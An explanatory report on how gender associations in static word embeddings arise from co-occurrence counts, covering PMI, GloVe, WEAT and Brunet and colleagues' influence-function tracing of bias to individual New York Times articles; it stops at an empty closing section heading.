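# How documents that never use the measured words shape gender associations in word embeddings

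## How word embeddings turn word counts into associations

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called its vector, which a program learns from the words that appear near that word in a body of text. Researchers measure gender bias in these vectors by checking, for example, whether science words are closer to "he" than to "she". In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) traced one such science-and-gender score back to individual New York Times articles. Some of the articles that affected the score most contained none of the score's science or arts words, only synonyms of them and some of the male or female terms.

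Those articles would not appear in a search for texts containing both "he" and "science", so anyone who looked for the source of that score that way would have missed them. But an embedding is built only from which words appear near each other, so an article can affect the score only through these co-occurrences.

The embeddings discussed here are static, meaning each word has one vector wherever it appears. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) contrasts them with the contextual vectors of BERT, a later kind of language model that usually gives the same word different vectors in different contexts. Both kinds rely on an old idea from linguistics, that words which appear near similar words tend to have similar meanings. Rapp (2002), in *The Computation of Word Associations*, illustrates this with "red" and "blue", which both often appear near "color", "flower", "dress"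 and "car".

### Counting which words meet

Take three invented sentences and treat each as a whole document: "He became an astronomer." "The astronomer taught science." "She wrote poetry." Leave out "an" and "the", and say that two words meet, or co-occur, when they stand within two words of each other. That distance is the window. Each sentence then yields three pairs, and each pair goes into the table twice, once from either word's side, which makes 18 entries in all. The result is a co-occurrence matrix, with a row and a column for every word. Four of its eight rows look like this:

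| | he | became | astronomer | taught | science | she | wrote | poetry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| astronomer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| science | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| she | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Real matrices differ mainly in size. For their New York Times corpus, Brunet and colleagues used a vocabulary of 213,687 words and a window of eight words on either side. Many programs also give nearby words more weight. GloVe, the embedding method in that study, adds one third to the count, rather than one, when two words are three places apart.

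Raw counts favor common words, which meet everything. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, write it as

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot|D|}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)}$$

where #(w,c) is the count in the cell for words w and c, #(w) and #(c) are the two words' totals, and |D| is the sum of the whole table. For "he" and "astronomer" this gives log(1 × 18 / (2 × 4)) = log 2.25, or 0.81 in natural logarithms. The two words meet two and a quarter times as often as chance predicts. "He" and "became" also meet once, but their PMI is log 4.5, or 1.50, because "became" is the rarer word. This tilt toward rare words is a well-known weakness of the measure.

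"He" and "science" never meet, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Positive PMI, or PPMI, gets around this by setting every negative value to zero:

$$\mathrm{PPMI}(w,c)=\max(\mathrm{PMI}(w,c),\,0)$$

A row of PPMI values is already a usable word vector. To compare two of them, researchers take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

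The cosine of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The row for "he" now holds 1.50 under "became" and 0.81 under "astronomer". The row for "science" holds 0.81 under "astronomer" and 1.50 under "taught". Only the "astronomer" column is nonzero in both rows, so the sum of the products is 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.66. Each row has a squared length of 2.92, so the product of the two lengths is also 2.92, and the cosine is 0.66 / 2.92, about 0.23. The rows for "she" and "science" have no nonzero column in common, so their cosine is 0. "Science" is therefore closer to "he" than to "she", even though "science" and "he" never appear together in the corpus.

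### Compressing the counts

Rows with hundreds of thousands of entries, most of them zero, are awkward to work with. Embedding methods replace each word's row with a few hundred numbers (200 in the New York Times study).

The oldest of the common methods is truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD rewrites a table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. The truncated version keeps only the strongest few hundred patterns, which give the closest copy of the table, in squared error, that is possible with that number of patterns. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) applies truncated SVD to a table of how often each word appears in each passage. Because words share the remaining patterns, the copy can have a positive value where the original had a zero.

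Skip-gram, the method that the word2vec program made popular, learns word vectors without building a table of counts. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) describes its aim as finding vectors that help predict the words around a given word. Predicting over a whole vocabulary is slow, so the paper introduces a shortcut called negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbors, the program draws random words (5 to 20 for a small corpus, as few as 2 to 5 for a large one) and adjusts the vectors so that they distinguish the real neighbor from the random words. Each word gets two vectors, one for when it is the center of the window and one for when it is part of another word's context. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the vectors still reflect word counts, since at the optimum the dot product of a word vector and a context vector equals the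 PMI of the two words minus a constant.

GloVe, by Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, works openly on the table of counts. Its starting point is that third words reveal how two words differ. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" less than a tenth as likely, while "water" and "fashion" were about equally likely near either. To build such ratios into the vectors, GloVe minimizes the following loss:

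$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i\cdot u_j+b_i+c_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

V is the number of words in the vocabulary, and X_ij is the count of word j in the context of word i. w_i is the vector of word i, and u_j is the context vector of word j. The numbers b_i and c_j, one for each word in each role, largely account for how common the words are. The bracket is the gap between the prediction and the logarithm of the actual count. Training adjusts all the vectors and numbers together to shrink the squared gaps. The weight f(X_ij) is (X_ij/100)^{3/4} for counts below 100 and 1 otherwise, so a pair of words with a count of 1 gets a weight of about 0.03.

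GloVe gives a weight of zero to any pair of words that never co-occur, so the pair drops out of the sum. Pennington and colleagues put the share of such pairs at 75 to 95 percent, depending on the vocabulary and the corpus. GloVe therefore has no target for "he" and "science" in the three sentences, and how close their vectors end up is a by-product of fitting the pairs that do co-occur. Skip-gram differs slightly because a random draw can pick "science" as a false neighbor of "he", which pushes the word vector of "he" away from the context vector of "science".

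It is unclear how much the choice of method matters for general quality. Levy and colleagues tuned PPMI, truncated SVD, skip-gram and GloVe in similar ways and found that none was consistently best on standard tests of word similarity and analogy. Those tests do not isolate indirect links between words, so the methods may still differ in how they respond to such links.

### From cosines to a bias score

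The score in the New York Times study is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modeled it on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that measures how quickly people pair concepts, but used cosines instead of reaction times.

WEAT needs four sets of words. The target words make up X and Y, which must be equally large, and the attribute words make up A and B. Brunet and colleagues list these for the science-and-arts version:

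| Set | Words |
|---|---|
| Science (X) | science, technology, physics, chemistry, einstein, nasa, experiment, astronomy |
| Arts (Y) | poetry, art, shakespeare, dance, literature, novel, symphony, drama |
| Male (A) | male, man, boy, brother, he, him, his, son |
| Female (B) | female, woman, girl, sister, she, her, hers, daughter |

The list of eight science words includes "astronomy" but not "astronomer", "physicist", "chemist" or "scientist". An obituary of a male physicist could therefore fill a full column without using any of the eight.

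For each target word w, the test takes the average cosine with the male words and subtracts the average cosine with the female words:

$$s(w,A,B)=\underset{a\in A}{\mathrm{mean}}\cos(w,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\mathrm{mean}}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

$$d=\frac{\underset{x\in X}{\mathrm{mean}}\;s(x,A,B)-\underset{y\in Y}{\mathrm{mean}}\;s(y,A,B)}{\underset{w\in X\cup Y}{\mathrm{std\text{-}dev}}\;s(w,A,B)}$$

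Suppose that each target set has two words and each attribute set just one, with these invented cosines:

| Target word | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| science | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| physics | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| poetry | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| dance | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The science words average 0.15 and the arts words −0.15, so the numerator is 0.30. The sample standard deviation of the four differences is 0.183, so d = 0.30 / 0.183, or about 1.64. A positive score means that the science words lean male relative to the arts words. The score would still be positive if both sets lay closer to "she" than to "he", as long as the arts words leaned further female.

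Caliskan and colleagues got a d of 1.24 for science against arts, using GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. This is high, since the maximum with eight words in each target set is about 1.94. But d is a poor measure of how large an association is, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Dividing every cosine in the example by ten leaves d at 1.64, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) draws a similar conclusion from experiments on job titles in two language models: WEAT can confirm that a bias exists but not measure its size. The same caution applies to a change in d after someone removes an article from the corpus.

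### Documents with both words, one word or neither

The matrix for a corpus is the sum of the matrices for its documents, so we can identify exactly which counts each document supplies. For a measured pair such as "he" and "science", these counts depend on whether the document contains both words, one of them or neither.

A document that contains both "he" and "science" adds to the row for each word. It also adds to the cell where the "he" row crosses the "science" column, but only if the two words appear close enough together. Articles in the New York Times corpus average about 690 words, and the window reaches eight words either way, so an article can contain both words many times without the two ever appearing within eight words of each other. Even so, documents with both words are the only ones included in an explicit-pair count, the kind of bias analysis that tallies texts in which the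 measured words appear together.

"He became an astronomer" contains only one word of the pair, so it adds to the row for "he" but not to the row for "science". Still, the two rows would not have a cosine of 0.23 without it. The cosine also depends on "The astronomer taught science", which adds to the row for "science" but not to the row for "he". The puzzling New York Times articles likewise contained gendered words from the test, but used synonyms instead of its science or arts words.

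"She wrote poetry" contains neither "he" nor "science", so it adds nothing to either word's row of counts. Removing it still lowers the cosine between "he" and "science" from 0.23 to 0.12, because the table's total falls from 18 to 12 and every PMI value falls with it. The drop is this large because the corpus has only nine words. The New York Times corpus has 976 million tokens, so removing one article hardly changes the total. In a compressed embedding, a document with neither word can also affect the pair through the vectors of other words. For example, a sentence about an astronomer and a telescope changes the counts behind the vectors for "astronomer", and training fits the vectors for "he" and "science" to those.

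Documents are sorted separately for each pair of words. WEAT's 16 target words and 16 attribute words make 256 pairs. "She wrote poetry" contains neither "he" nor "science", but it is a direct co-occurrence of "she" and "poetry". A document lacks both words of all 256 pairs only if it contains none of the target or attribute words.

### What "second-order" means

Researchers classify direct and indirect links between words by order, but they do not all number the orders the same way. In the most common usage, two words have a first-order link when they appear together and a second-order link when they appear with the same other words. Apsel and Jones (2025), in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, give "boat" and "dock" as an example of a first-order link and "boat" and "ship", which may seldom appear together, as an example of a second-order link. Rapp uses the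 terms the same way, with synonyms as the standard second-order case, and so do Levy and colleagues.

Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, start counting at shared context words rather than at direct co-occurrence. They say two words have "first-order overlap" when they share a context word, and use "second-order" for words whose context words differ but share contexts of their own. In their example from a British corpus, "Communist" often describes "Party" and "British" often describes "Government". The two adjectives rarely swap places, but both appear with nouns such as "authorities".

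| Chain of meetings | Most common name | Name in Schlechtweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| he – science | direct, or first-order, co-occurrence | first-order co-occurrence |
| he – astronomer – science | second-order co-occurrence | first-order overlap |
| he – astronomer – observatory – physicist – science | higher-order co-occurrence | second-order overlap |

This difference can mislead readers of Schlechtweg and colleagues, who report that PPMI vectors do not register second-order information. The finding applies to the longer chain in the last line of the table, which PPMI rows miss. In the common sense of the term it would be false, because the cosine of 0.23 came from PPMI rows through the single shared word "astronomer".

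The rest of this report uses the co-occurrence terms in their common sense. Direct co-occurrence means that the two measured words appear together, either within the window or, in studies that count by passage, in the same passage. Second-order co-occurrence means that each word appears with the same third word. Higher-order co-occurrence means that the two words are connected only by a chain of two or more intermediate words. A pair can be linked in several of these ways at once, and words that often appear together usually share neighbors too.

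Some embeddings deliberately combine first-order and second-order similarity. Pennington and colleagues proposed adding each word's context vector to its word vector. Levy and colleagues showed that the cosine between two such sums contains terms for how much the words share contexts and terms for how strongly they tend to occur together. A high cosine alone is therefore not enough to determine which of the two produced it.

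Brunet and colleagues call the links that synonyms provided in the New York Times articles "secondary co-occurrences". They do not divide these links by chain length, so the term can cover both second-order and higher-order links.

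## Tracing gender bias in New York Times articles to single documents

Brunet and colleagues define an article's contribution to a bias score as the difference between the score with the article in the corpus and the score without it. They call this difference the differential bias. For a score B, an embedding w trained on the whole corpus and an embedding w̃ trained on the corpus minus some part p, it is

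$$\Delta_p B=B(w)-B(\tilde w)$$

In Brunet and colleagues' main analysis, B is the WEAT effect size for science against arts, and p is one article, though p could also be a paragraph or everything by one author. A positive value means that the article raises the score, so deleting it should lower the score. A negative value means the reverse. They report each value as a percentage of the score for the full corpus, which was 1.14. The highest value, 0.38 percent, is for an obituary of an astronomer, so deleting that article should lower the score to about 1.136.

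Brunet and colleagues trained GloVe on the full corpus of 1,412,846 articles, published between January 1987 and June 2007, and used influence functions to estimate the effect of deleting each article. Finding these values directly would require training a new embedding and measuring again after each deletion.

### Estimating the effect of a deletion

An influence function approximates how much a trained model's parameters would change if the training data changed slightly. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017 (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, *Under the Influence*, 2026).

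Training ideally stops where the loss is at its lowest. At that point the gradient, which is the slope of the loss in every direction, is zero. A small change in the data changes the loss slightly, so the old parameters now sit on a gentle slope, and the new lowest point is a short distance away. The influence function estimates that distance from the slope and the curvature:

$$\tilde\theta\approx\theta^{*}-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\sum_{k}\left[\nabla L(\tilde z_k,\theta^{*})-\nabla L(z_k,\theta^{*})\right]$$

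θ* is the trained parameters, θ̃ is the estimated new parameters and n is the number of data points. The sum includes each data point that changes from z_k to z̃_k, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one data point. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Because the formula uses the inverse of H, the parameters move farther in directions where the loss curves gently than where it curves sharply.

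In GloVe, the data points are the rows of the co-occurrence matrix, one for each word. Deleting an article subtracts its counts from the matrix, which changes many rows at once. The New York Times embedding has 213,687 words, each with two vectors of 200 numbers and two constants, or about 86 million parameters. The full Hessian is difficult to work with because it would have 86 million rows and as many columns.

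Brunet and colleagues got around this with one simplifying assumption. For the purpose of the estimate, they froze the context vectors u_j and the constants b_i and c_j at their trained values and let only the word vectors w_i move. Each word then has a problem of its own, separate from every other word's. Its vector has to bring its dot products with the frozen context vectors as close as possible to the logarithms of its counts, which is a weighted linear regression. The Hessian becomes block-diagonal: it consists of 213,687 separate blocks of 200 by 200 numbers, with zeros everywhere else. The block for word i is

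$$H_i=2\sum_{j=1}^{V}f(X_{ij})\,u_ju_j^{\top}$$

where each term is a 200-by-200 table of products of the entries of one context vector, weighted by GloVe's function f. With the Hessian in this form, the change in one word's vector is quick to compute:

$$\tilde w_i\approx w_i-H_i^{-1}\bigl(g_i(\tilde X_i)-g_i(X_i)\bigr)$$

Here g_i is the gradient, with respect to w_i, of the word's share of the GloVe loss. X_i is the word's row in the full matrix, and X̃_i is the same row without the article's counts. Writing out the two gradients shows which parts of the article matter. Columns whose counts stay the same cancel, which leaves

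$$\tilde w_i-w_i\approx-2H_i^{-1}\sum_{j}\left[f(\tilde X_{ij})\,\tilde e_{ij}-f(X_{ij})\,e_{ij}\right]u_j$$

where e_ij is the gap between GloVe's prediction for a cell and the logarithm of the actual count, and ẽ_ij is the same gap with the new count. The shift in a word's vector is thus a weighted sum of the context vectors of its neighbors in the deleted article, transformed by the inverse Hessian.

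The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Train GloVe once on the full corpus.
2. For each article, subtract its counts from the co-occurrence matrix.
3. Apply the update to every WEAT word that appears in the article, and leave all other vectors alone.
4. Recompute the WEAT effect size with the updated vectors and subtract it from the original one.

An article never needs more than 32 updates, one for each WEAT word.

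Influence functions have a mixed reputation for neural networks. The formula assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction around a true minimum, which Sindlinger and colleagues point out is usually false for neural networks. Freezing the context vectors removes much of this problem because the fit becomes a weighted regression, whose loss never curves downward. The update would then be exact if the embedding were fully trained, the context vectors actually stayed fixed, and H_i were recalculated with the new counts. These conditions hold approximately when one article among 1.4 million is removed, but less well when thousands are removed at once.

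### An article with "he" and "astronomer" but not "science"

A hypothetical article about a man's career might use "he" near "astronomer" several times but contain none of the 16 science and arts words. "Astronomer" does not count as the test word "astronomy" because GloVe gives the two words separate rows and vectors. If "he" is also the only gendered test word in the article, the procedure updates only the vector for "he".

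Deleting the article lowers several counts in the row for "he", including the one under "astronomer". If that count is above 100 both before and after the deletion, both weights equal 1, and the part of the shift due to "astronomer" is

$$\tilde w_{\text{he}}-w_{\text{he}}\approx-2\log\left(\frac{X}{\tilde X}\right)H_{\text{he}}^{-1}\,u_{\text{astronomer}}$$

with X as the old count and X̃ as the new one. The minus sign means that the dot product of "he" and "astronomer" falls, as it should when the two words meet less often.

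A two-dimensional example shows how this affects "science". The vector for "he" is (1, 1) and the context vector for "astronomer" is (1, 0). "Science" appears in similar contexts to "astronomer", so its vector is also (1, 0), while the vector for "poetry" is (0, 1). "He" and "astronomer" co-occur 200 times, 10 of them in the article, so removing the article leaves 190. H for "he" multiplies every vector by 4. The logarithm of 200/190 is 0.051, so the vector for "he" shifts by −2 × 0.051 / 4 = −0.026 along the direction of "astronomer", to about (0.974, 1).

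| Pair | Cosine before deletion | Cosine after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| he – science | 0.707 | 0.698 |
| he – poetry | 0.707 | 0.716 |

"He" has moved away from "science" and toward "poetry", although the article contained neither word. Both changes lower the WEAT score, so the article has a positive differential bias.

Other articles had already linked "astronomer" to "science" by using the two words in similar contexts, so their vectors pointed in similar directions. If "astronomer" had pointed toward "poetry" instead, the same deletion would have raised the score. The effect of a document of this kind therefore depends on how the other documents in the corpus use its words.

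How those words are gendered elsewhere can also matter. According to slides for a talk by Brunet and colleagues, "he" occurs 3.53 times as often as "she" in the New York Times overall, 6.25 times as often near "engineer" and 0.55 times as often near "nurse". Neither "engineer" nor "nurse" is a WEAT word, but every article that places "he" near "engineer" adds to the counts from which GloVe learns the vector for "he".

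The example exaggerates the size of the effect. "He" is one of the most common words in the corpus, and each of its many neighbors adds a term to its Hessian. The inverse of its actual Hessian would be far smaller than one quarter, and one article would barely move the vector. "He" is also only one of eight male words, so a change in its cosines counts for one eighth of its size in WEAT. An article that noticeably affects the score must therefore contain something else.

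### Checking the estimates against retraining

Brunet and colleagues could not check the estimate for a single article by deleting it and retraining, because the WEAT score varies too much between training runs. GloVe starts from random vectors, so two embeddings trained on the same corpus can have different scores. Across ten training runs on the full New York Times corpus, the score had a standard deviation of 0.124, or about 11 percent of its mean. Removing the most influential article changes the score by an estimated 0.52 percent.

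They therefore deleted articles in sets. First they estimated every article's effect with each of the ten embeddings and averaged the results. Then they formed sets of 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 articles from those with the largest positive values and, separately, from those with the largest negative values. For each set, they deleted the articles, trained five new embeddings and compared the new scores with the prediction. They did the same on Simple English Wikipedia, a much smaller corpus of 29,344 articles and 17 million tokens, with sets of 10 to 1,000. They repeated everything with a second WEAT, which compares musical instruments and weapons by how close they lie to pleasant and unpleasant words.

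Predictions and results agreed closely. For science and arts, the squared correlation, r², was 0.995 in the New York Times and 0.986 on Wikipedia. For instruments and weapons, it was 0.997 and 0.993, respectively. An r² of 1 would mean that predictions and results fall exactly on a straight line. But each figure comes from only ten sets, which Brunet and colleagues picked because they expected large effects in opposite directions. These conditions make a high correlation easier to reach than a random choice of articles would. The estimates were also too small when a deletion reversed the score, although they still put the sets in the right order.

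Random deletions serve as a control. Deleting a random set of articles changed a score significantly in only two of 36 cases, both from Wikipedia and both affecting only the instruments and weapons test. Six of the random sets contained 10,000 New York Times articles each, and none of these changed a score significantly. Deleting a chosen set did so in 38 of 40 cases, and the two exceptions contained ten articles each.

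The size of the effects is striking. Deleting the 1,000 articles that raise the New York Times score most, or 0.07 percent of the corpus, was enough to make it negative, so that science words now leaned female relative to arts words. With 10,000 deletions the change was larger still, as the slides by Brunet and colleagues show:

| Articles deleted | Score in GloVe | Score in word2vec |
|---|---|---|
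| None | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| 10,000 that raise the score most | −1.27 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 that lower the score most | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The score of 1.7 is not far below the maximum of about 1.94. The word2vec results show that the selected articles also affect embeddings other than GloVe's. Brunet and colleagues used a version of word2vec called CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbors, the reverse of Skip-gram. CBOW's score fell almost to zero but did not turn negative. This response was weaker than GloVe's, as one might expect, since the articles were chosen by their effect on GloVe.

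Brunet and colleagues also measured bias by using the male and female words to define a gender axis, a direction in the embedding that runs from one group to the other, and checking where the science and arts words fell along it. Deleting the two sets of 10,000 articles moved the words in the expected directions. This measure uses the same 32 words as WEAT, so we cannot tell from it whether other words for science or gender would respond in the same way. The embeddings solved about as many word analogies as before, so their overall quality did not visibly decline.

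This gives good reason to trust the estimates for large sets of articles. It is less clear how far to trust them for a single article, since the smallest New York Times set had 100 articles.

### What the most influential articles contain

For the vast majority of articles, the estimated effect is very close to zero. If all articles contributed equally, each would account for about 0.00007 percent of the score. The 50 most influential ones, 25 in each direction, have values of at least 0.18 percent, some 2,500 times as much. Brunet and colleagues list their titles, of which these are a selection:

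| Articles that raise the score | Percent | Articles that lower the score | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaj Aage Strand, 93, Astronomer At the U.S. Naval Observatory | 0.38 | Hormone Therapy Study Finds Risk for Some | −0.52 |
| Gunman in Iowa Wrote of Plans In Five Letters | 0.32 | For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky | −0.50 |
| Fred Gillett, 64; Studied Infrared Astronomy | 0.29 | Sorting Through the Confusion Over Estrogen | −0.49 |
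| The Guide | 0.25 | Einstein Letters Tell of Anguished Love Affair | −0.26 |
| 60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences | 0.19 | 2 Equity Firms Set to Acquire Neiman Marcus | −0.19 |

Brunet and colleagues read all 50 articles and found that most of their effects on the bias score made sense. Articles that raise the score mainly describe the work of male scientists and engineers, and several are obituaries. The article on the Academy of Sciences lists new members who were almost all men. Many of the articles that lower the score include interviews with female doctors or scientists.

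A few articles changed the score in the opposite direction from what their content suggests. "The Guide", a listing of events on Long Island, announces an astronomy event hosted by a group called Woman in Science, but it raises the score. An article's value is the net result of every test word in it and all their neighbors, so the rest of a long listing can outweigh one mention of women in science. Brunet and colleagues judged only two or three of the 50 articles to be unrelated to gender, science or the arts.

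In the same reading, Brunet and colleagues found that some of the most influential articles contain only synonyms of the science and arts words, not the words themselves. They do not say how many, which ones, or whether these articles raised or lowered the score. They conclude that secondary co-occurrences can have a very strong impact, and that an analysis limited to co-occurrences between WEAT words would miss some of the most influential documents.

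An explicit-pair count would give a zero to an article that never uses the measured words, however wide the window, even if the article's estimated effect is among the 50 largest out of 1.4 million. One such article is enough to show that the count can miss influential documents. Measuring how much it misses in total would require counting these articles or summing their effects.

The titles do not help to identify the documents that contain no test words. Thirteen of the 50 titles contain "astronomy", "astronomer" or "astronomers", and ten of those contain only "astronomer" or "astronomers", which are not test words. But an obituary of an astronomer is likely to use the test word "astronomy" somewhere in the text.

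One of the listed articles does seem to fit the description. *Sorting Through the Confusion Over Estrogen* (Brody, 2002) reviews the evidence on hormone replacement therapy after menopause. It often mentions studies, clinical trials and researchers, but it contains none of the 16 science and arts words. The closest match is in the name of a journal, *The Journal of Neuroscience*. The article does contain common gendered test words such as "she", "her" and "he". It ranks third among the articles that lower the score, with a value of −0.49 percent.

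The probable reason is an acronym, and has little to do with how the article portrays women. Brody discusses a trial, the Heart and Estrogen/Progestin Replacement Study, and refers to it seven times as HERS. The WEAT lists contain "nasa" and "einstein" in lower case, which suggests that Brunet and colleagues converted the corpus to lower case. If so, GloVe would have treated the acronym and the pronoun "hers", one of the eight female words, as the same word. In the article, "hers" would then have appeared near words such as "study", "trial" and "findings". These words probably appear near "science" in other articles, so the vector for "hers" would have moved toward the science words and lowered the score.

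Three more of the 25 articles that lower the score have "estrogen" or "hormone therapy" in their titles, including the one at the top of the list. They may well be on the list because of the same trial. Brunet and colleagues do not discuss the acronym, but they mention that many of the most influential articles contain "hers".

If this explanation is right, the article moved "hers" relative to "science" indirectly, through words that appear near both, without the two appearing near each other. But the link would then come from an accident of spelling, so the article's high rank would not be evidence that reporting on women's health research weakens a stereotype.

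### Why rare test words matter so much

Brunet and colleagues noticed that a large share of the most influential articles either contained "hers" or dealt with astronomy. "Hers" and "astronomy" are the rarest words in their respective lists. They then compared each test word's frequency with how much its position relative to the other test words changed after the deletions. Rarer words moved more, and the logarithm of a word's frequency was closely related to the size of the change (r² = 0.828).

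The update formula suggests two reasons why a single article affects rare words more. First, the article makes up a larger share of a rare word's counts. If an article contributes five of a word pair's 10,000 co-occurrences, deleting it changes the logarithm of the count by about 0.0005. If the pair has only 200 co-occurrences, the change is about 0.025, which is 50 times as large. Second, the regression has less data for fitting a rare word's vector. The word has fewer neighbors and lower counts, so its Hessian has fewer and smaller terms. The inverse of the Hessian is therefore larger, and the same change in the counts moves the vector further.

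WEAT does not compensate for this, because it gives each word in a list the same weight. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2023) reports counts of the same eight female words in the English Wikipedia. "Her" appeared 3,720,408 times and "hers" 5,706 times. "Hers" accounts for about 0.07 percent of the occurrences of these eight words but for one eighth of the female average in WEAT. Its share in the New York Times may differ, but the imbalance is likely to be similar.

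Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that this makes WEAT easy to manipulate, because a handful of well-chosen documents can change the vectors of a few rare words and therefore the score. They say this partly explains why deleting 0.07 percent of the articles could reverse the score. The reversal therefore happened in considerable part because the score depends on a few words that the newspaper seldom uses. It does not mean that those 1,000 articles were the source of most of the newspaper's gender bias. In the slides, they list measures that depend on more words as future work.

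The weakness affects the finding about synonyms more than the paper suggests. If an article contains no science or arts words, such as "astronomy", the procedure leaves the vectors of all 16 target words unchanged. The article's entire estimated effect must then come from moving the vectors of the male and female words. One article can hardly move most of these because the words are very common, but "hers" is an exception. Such an article is therefore most likely to reach the top 50 if it contains "hers", as Brody's article apparently did. An article that only pairs "he" with "astronomer" works by the same mechanism, but its effect is probably far too small to appear on the list.

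Indirect links can still matter. Many articles put "he" near "astronomer", "engineer" or "physicist", and thousands of tiny effects can add up to a large one. But the top of a ranking of single articles is a poor place to look for these links, because articles with rare test words tend to rank highest, whether their link to science is direct or indirect.

Word frequency also distorts scores of this kind, independently of deletions. Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words in Wikipedia five times, which preserved each word's frequency but removed its context, and with it any gender associations. Embeddings trained on the shuffled text still placed frequent words closer to the male words on average, with both GloVe and Skip-gram. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) varied the frequency of "he" in the corpus and found that when "he" was rare enough,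 GloVe made "war" and "battle" look more female than "hostess". *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proved that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

These results give reason to doubt that 1.14 accurately measures bias in the New York Times. They matter less for the comparison between articles, because deleting one article, or even 1,000, hardly changes how often "he" appears. The frequency of "hers" could change noticeably, though, if the deleted articles are the ones that use it most.

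### The comparison with PPMI

Brunet and colleagues also tested their method against a simpler one, which calculates the WEAT score from PPMI rows instead of GloVe vectors. The simpler method deletes each article's counts in turn and ranks the articles by how much the PPMI score changes. It is a sensible alternative because the two scores tend to agree, with an r² of 0.725 over 2,000 randomly generated sets of words.

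Brunet and colleagues ran the comparison on Simple English Wikipedia with the science and arts test. They deleted the articles that each method had selected, retrained GloVe ten times and averaged the change in its score:

| Articles deleted | Number | Chosen by PPMI | Chosen by influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that raise the score most | 10 | −4% | −40% |
| | 30 | −23% | −57% |
| | 100 | −50% | −147% |
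| | 300 | −67% | −187% |
| Those that lower the score most | 10 | −0.5% | +32% |
| | 30 | +20% | +53% |
| | 100 | +15% | +79% |
| | 300 | +47% | +84% |

A drop of more than 100 percent means the score became negative. In every row, the articles selected with influence functions had a larger effect on the score than those selected with PPMI. The gap is widest for ten articles, with a drop of 40 percent for influence functions and 4 percent for PPMI, but chance also matters most there. The Wikipedia score varied by about 16 percent of its mean between training runs, so even an average of ten runs has an uncertainty of around 5 percent, and the 4 percent drop may be due to chance. With 300 articles, influence functions had a little under three times the effect of PPMI.

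The PPMI score takes indirect links into account, so ignoring them can't be why it failed. It compares whole rows, which is why "he" and "science" had a cosine of 0.23 in the three invented sentences. An article that pairs "he" with "astronomer" changes the PPMI row for "he", so it can change the score without containing any of the measured science words.

The advantage of influence functions must therefore have other causes. The most obvious is that the test measured changes in GloVe, and the influence estimates used GloVe's own vectors and weights. PPMI also gives extra weight to rare neighbors and discards negative associations, and its rows miss links that run through longer chains of words. The experiment does not show how much each factor contributes.

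A fair test of explicit-pair counts would rank articles by how often their target and attribute words appear together, delete the top ones and retrain the embedding. Brunet and colleagues describe this kind of analysis as naive but do not report trying it. Another experiment would delete only articles without science or arts words and retrain. That would measure their combined effect on the bias without relying on estimates for individual articles.

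The method of Brunet and colleagues could also divide each article's effect into a direct and an indirect part. The supplement to their paper derives a "bias gradient", which gives the sensitivity of the score to each cell of the co-occurrence matrix. Multiplying each cell's gradient by the article's count for that cell and adding up the products gives another estimate of the article's effect. Only the rows of the 32 test words matter. They contain about 6.8 million cells, of which 512 join a target word to an attribute word. Adding up the products for those 512 cells separately would show how much of the estimated effect comes from explicit pairs and how much from everything else, but Brunet and colleagues did not publish this breakdown. McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, later used the gradient to reduce bias without deleting any text.

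The gradient is undefined for cells with a count of zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. So it can describe the effect of removing text from a corpus, but not the effect of adding text that brings two words together for the first time.

Neither version of the method gives any evidence about articles that contain no test word. The procedure has no vector to update for these articles, so it estimates their effect as exactly zero. In a real retraining, deleting them could still affect the measured bias, because it would change the context vectors that Brunet and colleagues froze.

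## How two words become similar without appearing together

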